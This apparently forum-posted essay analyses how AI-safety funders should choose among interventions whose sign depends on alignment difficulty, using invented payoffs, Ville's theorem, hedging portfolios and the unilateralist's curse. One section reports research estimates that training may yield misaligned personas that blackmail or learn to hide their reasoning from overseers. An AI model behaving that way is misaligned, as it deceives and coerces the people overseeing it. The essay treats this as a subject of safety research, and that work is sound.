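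In his winning essay, Elliott Thornley accepts that a person may have a set of credences. He proposes rejecting any action that is not best under any credence in the set and choosing one that is uniquely best under at least one. With overheads, this rule excludes funding both Slow and Lead but allows funding either alone. Clifton objected that being best under one credence is very weak support. For somebody who works at a relatively responsible AI company, for example, staying might be best under one credence but terrible under another, under which it would be better to leave and push for a pause.

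Jim Buhler, whose essay made the judges' shortlist, continued the debate with *Two ways not to handle uncertainty in cause prioritization*, published on 6 November and filed on the forum under *Moral uncertainty*.

### If misalignment is much worse than delay

With the assumed payoffs, Slow does only twice as much good in the hard world as it does harm in the easy one. Many people who favour a slowdown would say that ratio is too low, because losing control of advanced AI could kill everyone, whereas a delay would mean losing some years of benefits.

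A reader commenting on the article that ranked the three governance strategies by alignment difficulty objected that a moratorium is better even if the probability that alignment is hard is only modest, because misalignment would do so much more damage. The reader made an exception for anyone who thinks a moratorium has a reasonable chance of preventing friendly AI forever.

The objection changes the numbers but not the method. If a catastrophe would be twenty times as bad as a delay, and Slow is as likely to avert the catastrophe in the hard world as to cause the delay in the easy world, its payoffs might be (+60, −3). The threshold then falls from 33% to 3/63, or about 5%.

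SammyDMartin, who co-wrote the article, agreed that misalignment is much worse than a *successful* moratorium. But a half-successful one, which takes away the time careful developers need to build defences, could end in a catastrophe as bad as misalignment.

In the table, a catastrophe is worth −60 points in either world, and each of the last three rows adds one assumption to the second row.

| Assumption about Slow | Hard world | Easy world | Threshold |
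|---|---|---|---|
| The original payoffs | +6 | −3 | 33% |
| Misalignment is 20 times as bad as delay | +60 | −3 | 5% |
| A 5% chance that the slowdown becomes permanent, which is as bad as a catastrophe | +60 | −5.9 | 9% |
| A 10% chance that it fails and leads to a catastrophe | +60 | −8.7 | 13% |
| A 50% chance that it fails and leads to a catastrophe | +60 | −31.5 | 34% |

The writer's reply raises the threshold, but a small risk of failure isn't enough to restore its original value. That would take about a 47% chance that Slow leads to a catastrophe in the easy world. This seems high for a world in which existing methods can align AI, since the slowdown would have to fail, a careless developer would have to ignore those methods, and everyone else would have to be unable to stop the result. The writer conceded that a calculation with full probabilities would favour a moratorium more than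 the article's ranking does, especially for someone who expects short timelines or hard alignment.

The low chance that governments would adopt a moratorium raises the threshold once overhead is counted. If governments were only a twentieth as likely to act, both payoffs would shrink to a twentieth, (+3, −0.15), and the threshold without overhead would stay at 5%. But the overhead of 0.5 points would not shrink, and including it raises the threshold to 21%. A campaign that will probably achieve nothing therefore needs a higher *h* to justify it, even if failure does no harm.

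As the catastrophe gets worse relative to the delay, the delay matters less, and the threshold approaches *f*/(1 + *f*), where *f* is the chance that Slow leads to a catastrophe in the easy world. If *f* is 10%, the threshold can't fall below about 9%, however bad a catastrophe would be. The argument from unequal stakes then depends on whether slowing down prevents more catastrophes than it causes, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't help answer that.

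### How likely the hard world seems now

Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* contains figures that are closer to an estimate of *h* than forecasts of takeover or extinction are. At the start of 2024, he gave separate odds that each of three technical problems would be catastrophic.

Hubinger estimated a 5–10% chance that pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, would by itself produce a misaligned agent. By late 2025 he had lowered his estimate to 1–5%, because models had grown much larger and pre-training still seemed to produce predictors without goals of their own.

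Another was that reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results, would bring out a misaligned character, or *persona*. Hubinger put this at 10–15%. It has already happened in a mild form, but he thinks developers have seen only the easy version. The misaligned personas found so far write down their bad reasoning where people can read it. He suspects that much of this behaviour, such as blackmail, comes from fiction about AI. A weak model can imitate a fictional AI fairly well but is bad at imitating a real superintelligence. As models improve, training may favour personas based on the model's guess about how a superintelligence would behave, and those could be much better at hiding.

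The largest figure was the 20–25% for long-horizon training. He gives no new figures for this or for personas.

These numbers can be combined roughly, though not into a precise *h*. If the three problems are independent, the chance that at least one proves catastrophic is now 29–39%. If they overlap as much as possible, it is 20–25%, and if no two can occur together, it is 31–45%. Including the difficulty of overseeing systems cleverer than people would raise these totals. Two years of evidence about pre-training lowered the estimate that assumes independence by only about three percentage points, because most of the probability came from the other problems.

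Hubinger expects developers to succeed if they only need to train away faults that they can easily detect. On Chris Olah's scale of alignment difficulty, Hubinger thinks the Apollo level is still quite possible, but he is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P vs. NP.

Leike and Amodei are more hopeful, and Leike is encouraged by the improvement in Anthropic's models. Neither view implies a specific value of *h*, but someone who found that improvement convincing might reasonably put it at 10%.

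Funders whose estimates of *h* range from 10% to 45% fall on both sides of the original 33% threshold. At 10%, Lead is worth 2.1 points, and at 45%, Slow is worth about 1 point. If misalignment is twenty times as bad as delay and a slowdown can't backfire, the threshold falls to 5%, and even the optimist should fund Slow. If theoretical research is also an option, then with the original payoffs nobody in this range should fund Slow, because it becomes the best choice only when *h* reaches 60%. These funders' beliefs about the stakes and about failed slowdowns can therefore matter more than their disagreement about how hard alignment is.

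*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay reposted in 2026, gives a reason to distrust the whole calculation. It argues that forecasts of existential risk from AI do not come from any validated model or method, and that stating vague intuitions as numbers makes them look more rigorous than they are. It also argues that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection doesn't apply directly to a foundation, but the governments Slow hopes to persuade would have to answer it, because Slow pays for work towards an agreement that would limit what people may build.

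The doubts raised in the essay about Hubinger's figures are not evidence that alignment is easy. They matter little if the threshold is 5%, since an error of ten points would not change the decision, but they matter a great deal at 33%, where an error of five points can reverse it.

Better evidence about long-horizon training would help most. Hubinger wants to study it with *model organisms*, models that researchers train to have a known fault so they can test whether their methods detect and remove it. Taking the middle of each of his ranges and treating the problems as independent gives an *h* of 34%, at which Slow is worth less than 0.1 points. If experiments ruled out the long-horizon problem, *h* would fall to 15% and Lead would be worth 1.6 points. If they confirmed it, Slow would be worth the full 6. A foundation that waited for the results would expect 2.6 points from its grant.

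A good result from an actual experiment should lower *h* by less than this calculation assumes, because researchers who found and repaired a fault they had planted might still miss one that arose by accident in a more capable model. A bad result would be more informative, and Hubinger also values it as a way to convince others that the hard problems are real. The results would have to come before developers do much more long-horizon training, which he thinks they are clearly moving towards.

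## When a mix of sign-reversing interventions still does good

Slow and Lead cancel because their gains and losses match, but those of other pairs may not. Suppose a grant called *Trigger* pays for an international agreement that slows development only if agreed tests show that people are losing control of the most capable systems. It scores (+6, −1), and the small loss in the easy world comes from false alarms. A second grant, *Shield*, protects a careful developer's models from theft, so that the developer can keep its lead without hurrying. It scores (−2, +3), because in the hard world a secure lead encourages the developer to keep building something it can't control. These figures are also invented.

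Both grants are sign-reversing, but funding one of each gives 6 − 2 = 4 points in the hard world and −1 + 3 = 2 in the easy one. The foundation would get the same result from one grant each to theoretical research (P) and safety training (Q), neither of which can do harm.

| To Trigger | To Shield | Hard world | Easy world |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | – | +12 | −2 |
| $15m | $5m | +8 | 0 |
| $10m | $10m | +4 | +2 |
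| $5m | $15m | 0 | +4 |
| – | $20m | −4 | +6 |

Every split that gives Trigger more than a quarter but less than three quarters of the money does good in both worlds. The second row has the same payoffs as giving $20 million to P, and the fourth has the same payoffs as giving $20 million to Q. A foundation that refused all sign-reversing grants would therefore turn down portfolios that do as much good as the ones it accepts.

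Trigger's 6 points depend on tests that detect the danger in time, and a hard world may look easy until late. If the tests raised the alarm only 20% of the time in the hard world, Trigger would score (+1.2, −1) and the even split would lose 0.8 points in that world. Two grants to Trigger for every one to Shield would still give (+0.4, +1), but with an overhead of half a point per grant, no mix would do good in both worlds. With the original payoffs, the even split would still score (+3, +1) after the same overhead.

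### The theorem behind the favourable pair

For any list of interventions and any number of worlds, exactly one of these statements is true, provided that payoffs add up and grow in proportion to the money:

- Some mix of the interventions has a positive total payoff in every world.
- Some credence over the worlds gives every intervention an expected value of zero or less.

This is Ville's theorem, one of a family called theorems of the alternative. The easy half of the proof shows that the two statements can't both be true. The expected value of a mix is the sum of the expected values of its parts. If the mix does good in every world, its expected value is positive at any credence, so at least one part must have a positive expected value.

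For the other half, we can draw each of two interventions as an arrow on a graph, with its hard-world payoff on the horizontal axis and its easy-world payoff on the vertical axis. Mixes of the two fill the wedge between their arrows, and a mix that does good in both worlds lies in the upper-right quarter. If the wedge never enters that quarter, a straight line through the origin separates it from the quarter. The points on that line are the payoffs worth zero at one particular credence, and at that credence everything in the wedge is worth zero or less. The arrows for Slow and Lead both lie on the line for *h* = ⅓.

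With two interventions, the theorem can be checked by comparing their threshold credences. Trigger has an expected value of 7*h* − 1 and is worth funding when *h* is above 1/7. Shield has an expected value of 3 − 5*h* and is worth funding when *h* is below 3/5. These ranges overlap, so at least one grant is worth funding at every credence, and some mix of the two must do good in both worlds. The ranges for Slow and Lead touch only at 1/3. For the unfavourable pair, (+2, −3) and (−6, +1), neither grant is worth funding when *h* is between 1/7 and 3/5. The thresholds are the same as for Trigger and Shield because the payoffs are exactly reversed in sign.

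Ville's theorem assumes that nobody can fund a negative amount of an intervention. Gordan's theorem, from 1873, drops that assumption. In the notation of *Gordan's Theorem* (Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science, 2013), either A*x* < 0 has a solution, or Aᵀ*y* = 0 has a nonzero solution with no negative entries. For a funder, A holds the payoffs with their signs reversed, *x* holds the amounts given to each intervention, and *y*, scaled to add up to 1, is the credence. Funding a negative amount means paying for an intervention with the opposite payoff in every world. If that is possible, some mix does good in every world unless a single credence makes every intervention worth exactly zero. The two grants in the unfavourable pair are worth zero at different credences, so a funder who could reverse them both would have a good mix, which is Trigger and Shield.

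Farkas's lemma (1902) addresses the related question of whether non-negative amounts of the available interventions can produce a particular set of payoffs, such as (4, 2). *On a class of theorems equivalent to Farkas's lemma* (Perng, 2017) shows that 28 such results, including Ville's and Gordan's, imply one another. *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities* (Ball, 2023) combines 60 such results into one.

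Game theorists use the same reasoning. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, calls an action justifiable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other players will do. He proves that an action is justifiable exactly when no mixture of actions does strictly better whatever the others do. If we replace the other players with alignment difficulty, a foundation can justify leaving its money in the bank only if no mix of grants does good in every world. Some mix of Trigger and Shield does good in every world, so a foundation that can fund both can't justify leaving its money in the bank.

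A mix may need more than two grants to do good in more than two worlds. Suppose the ten-level difficulty scale is divided into three bands, and each of three grants does 3 points of good in a different band and 1 point of harm in each of the other two. Any two of the grants together do 2 points of harm in the remaining band, but all three together do 1 point of good in every band. The theorem holds here because at least one band must have a credence of one third or more, and the grant for that band then has an expected value of at least ⅓ of a point.

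This gets harder as a funder divides the possibilities more finely. With ten such grants, one for each level, each would have to do more than nine times as much good at its own level as harm at any other. Otherwise the harms from the other nine grants would cancel or outweigh the one gain, and the foundation would do no net good at any level.

### Portfolios that are good on every view

St Jules (2020), in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, applies the idea to funders who can't settle on single numbers for what their grants achieve. His example has three interventions, each with a range of possible expected effects on three groups. H is a global health programme, F helps farmed animals and W helps wild animals. H could be bad for farmed animals because people who live longer or become richer may eat more meat. The last row shows a budget of ten units that goes to one unit of H,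 four of F and five of W:

| | People in poverty | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| F | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| W | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| H + 4F + 5W | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

The low end of each range in the last row is the worst case for that group. For people it is 100 − 4 × 10 − 5 × 10 = 10, for farmed animals −300 + 4 × 100 − 5 × 10 = 50, and for wild animals −50 − 4 × 100 + 5 × 100 = 50. Each intervention could harm at least one group, but the portfolio helps all three even in the worst case. Any two of the interventions would leave one group that might lose. The portfolio remains safe even if the effects depend on one another, because the low ends already cover the worst case.

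St Jules recommends avoiding any portfolio that is worse than another on some plausible worldview and no better on any. He thinks rationality requires this of people who judge actions by their consequences. In the example, it rules out doing nothing. He also recommends choosing a portfolio that is better in expectation than doing nothing on every plausible worldview, if there is one. He describes this as closer to a personal preference. It rules out H, F and W individually and in pairs.

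He expects such portfolios to be common, because the best intervention for one purpose won't systematically be the most harmful for others. In one of his examples, a campaign that makes fish more expensive may lead people to eat more chicken, and one that makes chicken more expensive may lead them to eat more fish, but together the two campaigns can reduce consumption of both.

This expectation is reasonable where the harm is a side effect, since side effects vary from one intervention to another. It is less reasonable for policies about the pace of AI. Slow delays powerful systems, which helps in the hard world and does harm in the easy one. A funder who wants a favourable pair has to separate the benefit from the harm, for instance by making the delay conditional on evidence, as Trigger does, or easy to reverse.

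### If the mix is good, one of its parts already was

A commenter on the hedging post objected that the portfolio is unnecessary if effects on the three groups can be added together. For the proof, let *w*ᵢ be the amount given to intervention *i*, and let *a*ᵢⱼ be its worst-case effect on group *j*.

1. If the portfolio does no harm to any group in the worst case, then for each group the sum of *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢⱼ over all the interventions is zero or more.
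2. Adding up these sums over the groups gives a total that is also zero or more. It can be rearranged as the sum over interventions of *w*ᵢ times the intervention's own total worst-case effect.
3. The amounts *w*ᵢ are not negative, so at least one funded intervention must have a total worst-case effect of zero or more.

In the example, the total worst-case effects per unit are −250 for H, −10 for F and +80 for W. The portfolio has a worst case of 110, whereas spending all ten units on W has a worst case of 800. A reader might ask why anyone would prefer the portfolio.

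St Jules agreed that this was right for his illustration, but he described two situations in which the argument fails. In one, effects on different groups have no common scale, so someone who doesn't know how to weigh a chicken's suffering against a person's can't do the addition in step 2. In the other, the effects of the interventions are linked. If A's effect could be anything from −1 to 2, and B's effect is always 1 minus A's, then either might do harm on its own, but the two together always do 1 point of good.

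The objection is much stronger when the uncertainty is about how hard alignment is. People with rival moral views may have no common scale for value, but a point of value means the same in the hard world as in the easy one. A funder with a credence can also weight the value in the two worlds by *h* and 1 − *h* and add it up. The objection then follows from the easy half of Ville's theorem: if a mix does good in both worlds, at least one of its parts has a positive expected value.

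A moral view may also give a separate reason to care about each group. Farmed animals harmed by a health programme are real, so somebody could object on their behalf even if people gain more. But when the uncertainty is about how hard alignment is, only one world is real, so if alignment turns out to be hard, nobody lives in the easy world to complain that the foundation neglected it.

At *h* = 0.4, giving $20 million to Trigger is worth 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.8 for the even split and 2.0 for giving it all to Shield. Trigger alone is best when *h* is above one third, Shield alone is best when it is below, and all splits tie at exactly one third. So for a funder who has a single credence and wants the highest average, a mix is never better than funding only the better grant.

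Diminishing returns change this for large funders. If a second grant to Trigger does only half as much as the first, it is worth 0.9 points at *h* = 0.4, less than the 1.0 from a first grant to Shield. The foundation should then fund one of each. Splitting the money makes sense here because both grants have a positive expected value at that credence, whereas Slow and Lead never both have a positive expected value at the same credence.

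### People with a range of credences

Somebody with a range of credences in place of a single number may still have a reason to hold the mix, even without diminishing returns. Suppose a foundation can say only that *h* is between 0.1 and 0.65. Its $20 million then has these expected values at the two ends of the range:

| Plan | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| All to Trigger | −0.6 | +7.1 |
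| All to Shield | +5.0 | −0.5 |
| Even split | +2.2 | +3.3 |
| $8.3m to Trigger, $11.7m to Shield | +2.7 | +2.7 |

Neither grant is positive over the whole range of *h*, but both mixes are. This is the second situation that St Jules described. Any *h* low enough to make Trigger harmful on average makes Shield helpful, and any *h* high enough to make Shield harmful on average makes Trigger helpful.

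The foundation's best choice depends on its decision rule. If it judges each plan by its lowest expected value, it should choose the plan in the last row. Buchak discusses a less cautious rule, α-maximin, which takes a weighted average of a plan's highest and lowest expected values, with weight α on the highest. At α = 0.25, the last row scores 2.7 and Trigger alone scores 1.3. Trigger alone scores best once α is above about 0.42, so a funder can prefer it while still giving more weight to the lowest expected value than to the highest.

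The maximality rule excludes only doing nothing, which the mix beats at every credence in the range. It allows Trigger alone, Shield alone or any mix of the two. Elliott Thornley's rule allows either grant alone but excludes the mix, which ties for best at a credence of one third and is never the only best option.

The mix is also useful only if a foundation's range is very wide, reaching below 1/7 and above 3/5. Otherwise, one of the two grants never has a negative expected value within the range, and the foundation can fund that grant alone. The funders considered earlier, with estimates from 10% to 45%, could all agree to fund Shield. A foundation whose range ran from 20% to 60% could fund Trigger alone without expecting harm at any credence in that range.

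Suppose the foundation's range is wide enough, and it asks a panel of advisers, each with a different *h* from that range. Every adviser, except one at exactly one third, would tell it to drop one of the grants, though they would disagree about which. The mix may still be a sensible compromise, since all of them would prefer it to doing nothing. But knowing that the advisers rank the mix second doesn't help a foundation find the best action.

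The cautious rule also favours the mix only if the foundation applies it to its own contribution rather than to the overall outcome. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an election. Catalina can later improve the nation's welfare in proportion to how good her relationship is with the winning party, but she must build that relationship before the vote, and nobody can say how likely either party is to win. She should court both parties if she dislikes ambiguity about how much good she herself will do. If she instead dislikes ambiguity about how well the nation will fare, she should court only the party that would govern worse without her, because her help is needed most if that party wins.

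For the foundation, the hard world is the badly governed country. If the easy world is far better than the hard one whatever the foundation does, then a higher *h* means worse prospects for the world. A foundation that applied the cautious rule to the world as a whole would therefore judge every plan at *h* = 0.65 and give everything to Trigger.

### People averse to bad outcomes

Aversion to bad outcomes leads to the same choice even when the foundation has a single credence, just as it favoured P over an even split of P and Q. If the easy world is the better outcome, a foundation with Buchak's squared weights and an *h* of 0.4 chooses as if *h* were 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. At that credence, Trigger is worth about 3.5 points per grant and Shield is worth −0.2. The risk-averse foundation should therefore drop Shield, although a risk-neutral one with the same beliefs would value it at +1.

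The mix appeals to such a foundation only if its grants can change which world is worse, which could happen if the two worlds would be about equally good without them. With $20 million, the foundation can raise the hard world by at most 12 points while lowering the easy one by 2, so the easy world stays ahead if it starts more than 14 points ahead. Anyone who thinks losing control of AI would be a catastrophe puts the gap much higher than 14 points.

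A funder who rejects this kind of caution altogether, as Snowden does, is back to choosing a single grant unless returns diminish.

### People averse to having done harm themselves

The mix appeals most to funders who care about whether their own grants do harm. At *h* = 0.4, a foundation that gives all its money to Trigger has a 60% chance of making the world 2 points worse, while one that splits its money evenly never makes it worse. Greaves and colleagues call this concern about one's own impact *difference-making risk aversion*, and argue that it is inconsistent with pure benevolence, the desire for the world to be better.

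In one of their examples, a fair coin decides how good the world will be. If the agent does nothing, the outcome is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A raises these to 20 and 10. Option B leaves heads at 10 and raises tails to slightly more than 20, say 22. Both options give an even chance of 10, but the other outcome is 20 under A and 22 under B. Somebody who cared only about how good the world is would choose B. Somebody cautious about their own contribution could choose A, because it always adds 10, while B adds nothing on heads and 22 on tails.

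Another example shows how a group of cautious people can do worse together. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked, so if both people choose them, exactly one succeeds and together they save four lives. If each worries about having saved nobody, both choose the safe project, and together they still save four lives but do the harm twice.

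Two foundations that each held the mix could make the same mistake. Suppose each has $20 million, and running two programmes instead of one reduces the good a foundation does by half a point in either world. If both split their money evenly, the total is (+7, +3). If one funds only Trigger and the other only Shield, the total is (+8, +4), which is better in either world, but one of them will have done harm by its own count. A foundation that won't accept that possibility gives up a point of total value to avoid it.

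St Jules (2024) has some sympathy for the attitude but adds objections in *Better difference-making views*. The attitude treats doing nothing as a special baseline, which is hard to justify for somebody who judges actions only by their consequences. It also tends towards paralysis, because almost any action might prevent a tornado in one state of the world and cause one in another. If the two states are equally likely, acting doesn't change the chance of a tornado, but a person averse to causing harm gives more weight to the tornado caused than to the one prevented, and so does nothing.

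These objections also weaken his earlier recommendation to prefer portfolios that beat doing nothing on every view, because it uses the same baseline. He had already asked in 2020 whether doing nothing was the right baseline. One alternative in the later post is a rule that gives less than proportional weight to both very large harms and very large benefits, so that a possible huge harm no longer outweighs an equally large possible benefit. Under such a rule, a funder of Trigger and Shield would often go back to funding just one of them.

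The mix also doesn't satisfy someone with a strict moral rule against causing harm. In the hard world, Shield still helps a developer build something dangerous, and the good Trigger does elsewhere may not excuse this. St Jules notes that under some moral theories no benefit can make up for breaking a rule, so a portfolio with one forbidden grant is forbidden.

A foundation has practical reasons to avoid harm. If one of its grants goes badly wrong, donors may leave or governments may stop listening, which would reduce the good it could do later. The foundation can include these consequences in each grant's payoff. If the loss of trust subtracted 3 points whenever the total was negative, giving all $20 million to Trigger would score (+12, −5), worth 1.8 points at *h* = 0.4, and the even split would be better at 2.8. This argument doesn't depend on any special dislike of harm, but it does require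 evidence that people would notice the harm and hold it against the foundation. They might not, because they may never learn what would have happened without the grant.

### Spreading money across worldviews

Another proposal applies diversification to AI safety as a whole. One effective altruist has argued that nobody can estimate the chance that work on reducing extinction risk will do good, and that people disagree about which moral theory to judge the result by. The proposer concluded that even an individual donor should spread resources over several worldviews rather than bet on one out of ten. A critic objected, on much the same grounds as Landsburg, that this makes sense for a community but not for each of its members. The proposer answered that calculating an average does not work when the probabilities are unknown.

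The proposal divides money by moral view, which is the wrong division for dealing with uncertainty about alignment difficulty. A utilitarian and somebody who thinks mainly about rights may both want to avoid losing control of AI, and both need to know how hard alignment is before they can tell whether Slow helps. If each funds a favourite project under the same mistaken belief about difficulty, both projects may do harm. Spreading money between moral views would protect against this only if the views happened to favour projects with offsetting payoffs.

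Safe grants can also make a doubtful one look safer than it is. Suppose that nine grants for other causes are each worth 0.5 points in either world, and a tenth goes to Slow. The total is (+10.5, +1.5), which is positive in both worlds only because of the other nine grants, and they would do as much good without Slow. Replacing Slow with another safe grant would give (+5, +5), and Slow is the better choice only if *h* is above 39%. The foundation therefore still has to estimate *h*, which it wanted to avoid.

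The proposer went further and gave AI safety no weight at all in such a portfolio, for lack of a firm credence above 50% that the work does good. That cut-off is too strict, because it is correct only when the possible good and the possible harm are equal in size. Slow needs a credence of one third and Trigger one of 1/7, while research at (4, 0) and training at (0, 2) need no minimum. A funder doesn't need a firm number to use these thresholds. Anyone certain that *h* is between 20% and 60% can fund Trigger and expect it to do good.

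## Funders who pay for opposite interventions

A foundation that finds it is funding both Slow and Lead can drop one. If one foundation funds Slow and another funds Lead, neither controls the other's money, and each may be acting sensibly on its own beliefs.

### The game between two foundations

Suppose two foundations have $10 million each and want the same things for the world. The worried foundation puts *h*, the probability of the hard world, at 0.6, and the hopeful foundation puts it at 0.2. The threshold between Slow and Lead is one third, so the worried foundation funds Slow, which it values at 2.4 points, and the hopeful foundation funds Lead, which it values at 1.2. The two grants cancel out in both worlds, so together the foundations spend $20 million and achieve (0, 0).

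The two foundations could instead have funded *Common*, a programme that protects hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks. It scores (+1, +1) per $10 million, an invented figure like the others. It is sign-stable, and both foundations value two grants to it at 2 points. Assume also that theoretical research and safety training already have all the money they can use, because the hopeful foundation would otherwise prefer safety training to Lead.

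In this table, each cell gives the expected value of everything the two foundations fund, first by the worried foundation's credence and then by the hopeful one's:

| | Hopeful foundation funds Lead | Hopeful foundation funds Common |
|---|---|---|
| Worried foundation funds Slow | 0, 0 | +3.4, −0.2 |
| Worried foundation funds Common | −1.4, +2.2 | +2, +2 |

In the top right cell, for example, Slow and Common together score (+7, −2). The worried foundation values that at 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 2 = 3.4 points, and the hopeful one at 0.2 × 7 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.2.

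Regardless of the other's choice, the worried foundation gets 1.4 points more from Slow than from Common, and the hopeful one gets 0.2 points more from Lead than from Common. If each follows its own judgement, both get 0 points, but if both choose Common, each gets 2. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

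The dilemma arises only when the funders disagree fairly widely about *h*. Slow beats Common only when *h* is above 4/9 (about 44%), and Lead beats Common only when *h* is below 2/9 (about 22%). A foundation whose estimate falls between 2/9 and 4/9 would fund Common even without an agreement with the other funder.

The two foundations could also pool their beliefs. At the average of their credences, 0.4, Slow is worth 0.6 points, Lead −0.6 and Common 1, so they would choose Common, as they would if they kept their own beliefs and bargained. The two methods can also lead to different grants. If the worried foundation's *h* were 0.9, the average would be 0.55 and Slow would be worth 1.95 points, so foundations that pooled their beliefs would choose Slow. Foundations that bargained would still choose Common, because both would still prefer 2 points to 0.

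### Trading with an opponent

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) describes this kind of bargain between people with different moral views. He defines moral trade as trade that those differences make possible. In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting a gun control bill, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity supporting it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts would work against each other. Both would rather see the $2,000 go to Oxfam, an aid charity they both like, so they agree to give it there instead.

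The sums don't have to match. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, the two could swap $1,000 each and leave his remaining $9,000 with the gun control charity. The same goes for the foundations. If the hopeful one had $40 million for Lead and the worried one had $10 million for Slow, moving $10 million from each into Common would raise the total by 2 points in both worlds and leave three $10 million grants for Lead.

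Ord also considers donors who each think their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca then believes that Christopher's $1,000 cancels only $500 of hers, so the two gifts together are worth $500 to her cause. If they both give to Oxfam instead, it receives $2,000, so she should agree if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her lobbyists. The same holds for Christopher. People may well overrate their own side, because they find its arguments stronger and expect others to agree.

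Suppose the foundations have the same opinion of their grantees. The worried one now thinks Lead does 1.2 points of harm. It expects 2.4 points of benefit from Slow, so it values the pair at 1.2 points. The hopeful one values the pair at 0.6. Two grants to Common are still worth 2 points to each foundation, so both should still take the deal. The worried foundation would refuse only if each grant to Common were worth less than 0.6 points, a quarter of what it expects from Slow.

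### When the disagreement is about facts

By Ord's definition, the two foundations aren't engaged in moral trade, because they have the same values. He notes that differing beliefs can also give people a reason to trade, as when one investor sells a share that another expects to rise. But people who disagree about facts can share their evidence, which may remove the need for a bargain.

Suppose both foundations once put *h* at 50%. The worried one then ran experiments in which models hid their faults, which raised its odds on the hard world from 1 to 1.5. The hopeful one ran different experiments in which training reliably fixed them, which lowered its odds from 1 to 0.25. If the two sets of evidence are independent, the foundations can combine them by multiplying these odds, which gives 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, or an *h* of about 27%. This is lower than the average of the two credences because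 the hopeful foundation's evidence was stronger. At 27%, Common is the best of the three grants for both foundations, so neither has to compromise.

If the foundations have read the same papers and still disagree, sharing evidence will add little, because they differ in how much they trust it or in their prior beliefs.

Because the foundations disagree about a fact, they can still make a deal that opponents in a moral dispute would rarely have. They could spend $10 million on a study of alignment difficulty and agree to put the other $10 million into Slow if the study indicates a hard world or into Lead if it indicates an easy one. If the study is right 80% of the time in either world, the worried foundation values this plan at 2.9 points and the hopeful one at 2.2. Both prefer it to two grants to Common, because in either world the study would usually direct the money to the grant that does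 good. Any foundation whose *h* is above about 11% would make the same choice.

The plan depends on a good test. If models always pass it in the easy world and fail it only 20% of the time in the hard world, the worried foundation would expect to lose about 1 point, because the money would usually go to Lead even when alignment is hard. The hopeful foundation would expect to gain 1.7 points. Both would do better with Common.

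### The unilateralist's curse

The number of funders able to act also matters, and there may be more than two. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. In one of its scenarios, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying aerosols. Nineteen decide that the harm would exceed the benefit, but one decides the opposite and sprays, so the planet cools. In a real case, many people could have released rabbits in Australia, and in 1859 one landowner released a dozen or two. Rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

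In their model, the action has a true value that nobody knows. Each actor estimates that value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Let the true value be −1, so that the action is harmful, and let the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead by mistake when the error is greater than 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. With *N* actors judging independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

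1 − (1 − 0.159)ᴺ

| Actors | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

The group acts too often even though nobody in the model is selfish or has a biased estimate, because the member with the most favourable estimate decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

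Their remedy, the *principle of conformity*, is for each actor to become less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the group's excess. Actors can do this by sharing what they know before deciding, or by adjusting their own estimates. An actor whose decision matters only when everybody else has declined should estimate the action's value on the assumption that they have. If true values are as likely to be good as bad and vary about as much as the errors do, two actors should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on an estimate above 1. Actors can also keep their opinions but let a law, a custom or a majority vote decide. Where a vote isn't possible, each can hold back unless it thinks a majority of those able to act would approve.

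The foundations could try the first remedy, sharing evidence, but it has a theoretical limit. Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people who start from the same probabilities, and who know each other's conclusions, can't disagree. But as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, real people often start from different probabilities, and they often still disagree after a thorough discussion.

They also raise an objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most people with his security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Past societies may also have discouraged independent action so strongly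 that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that people still conform by reflex, institutions still punish dissenters, and new ideas are still hard to find. It therefore regards a general principle of conformity as one more drag on progress, and recommends arguing from the specific harms of an action instead. One commenter pointed out that the model assumes everyone is pursuing the same common good, which the Church and Galileo were not. Another suggested that people develop their views independently but use many views together for important choices.

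Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but questions how often it matters, since many institutions already deal with the problem. For example, a chemist should send a promising molecule on to trials despite possible side effects, because the trials exist to catch them. Armstrong considers the curse most serious for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three.

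That list is a better guide for AI funders than the history of heroic dissenters, because Ellsberg's critics could see the effects of his leak within a few years, but if a grant speeds up a dangerous race, people may not find out in time to correct it.

### Mistakes in both directions

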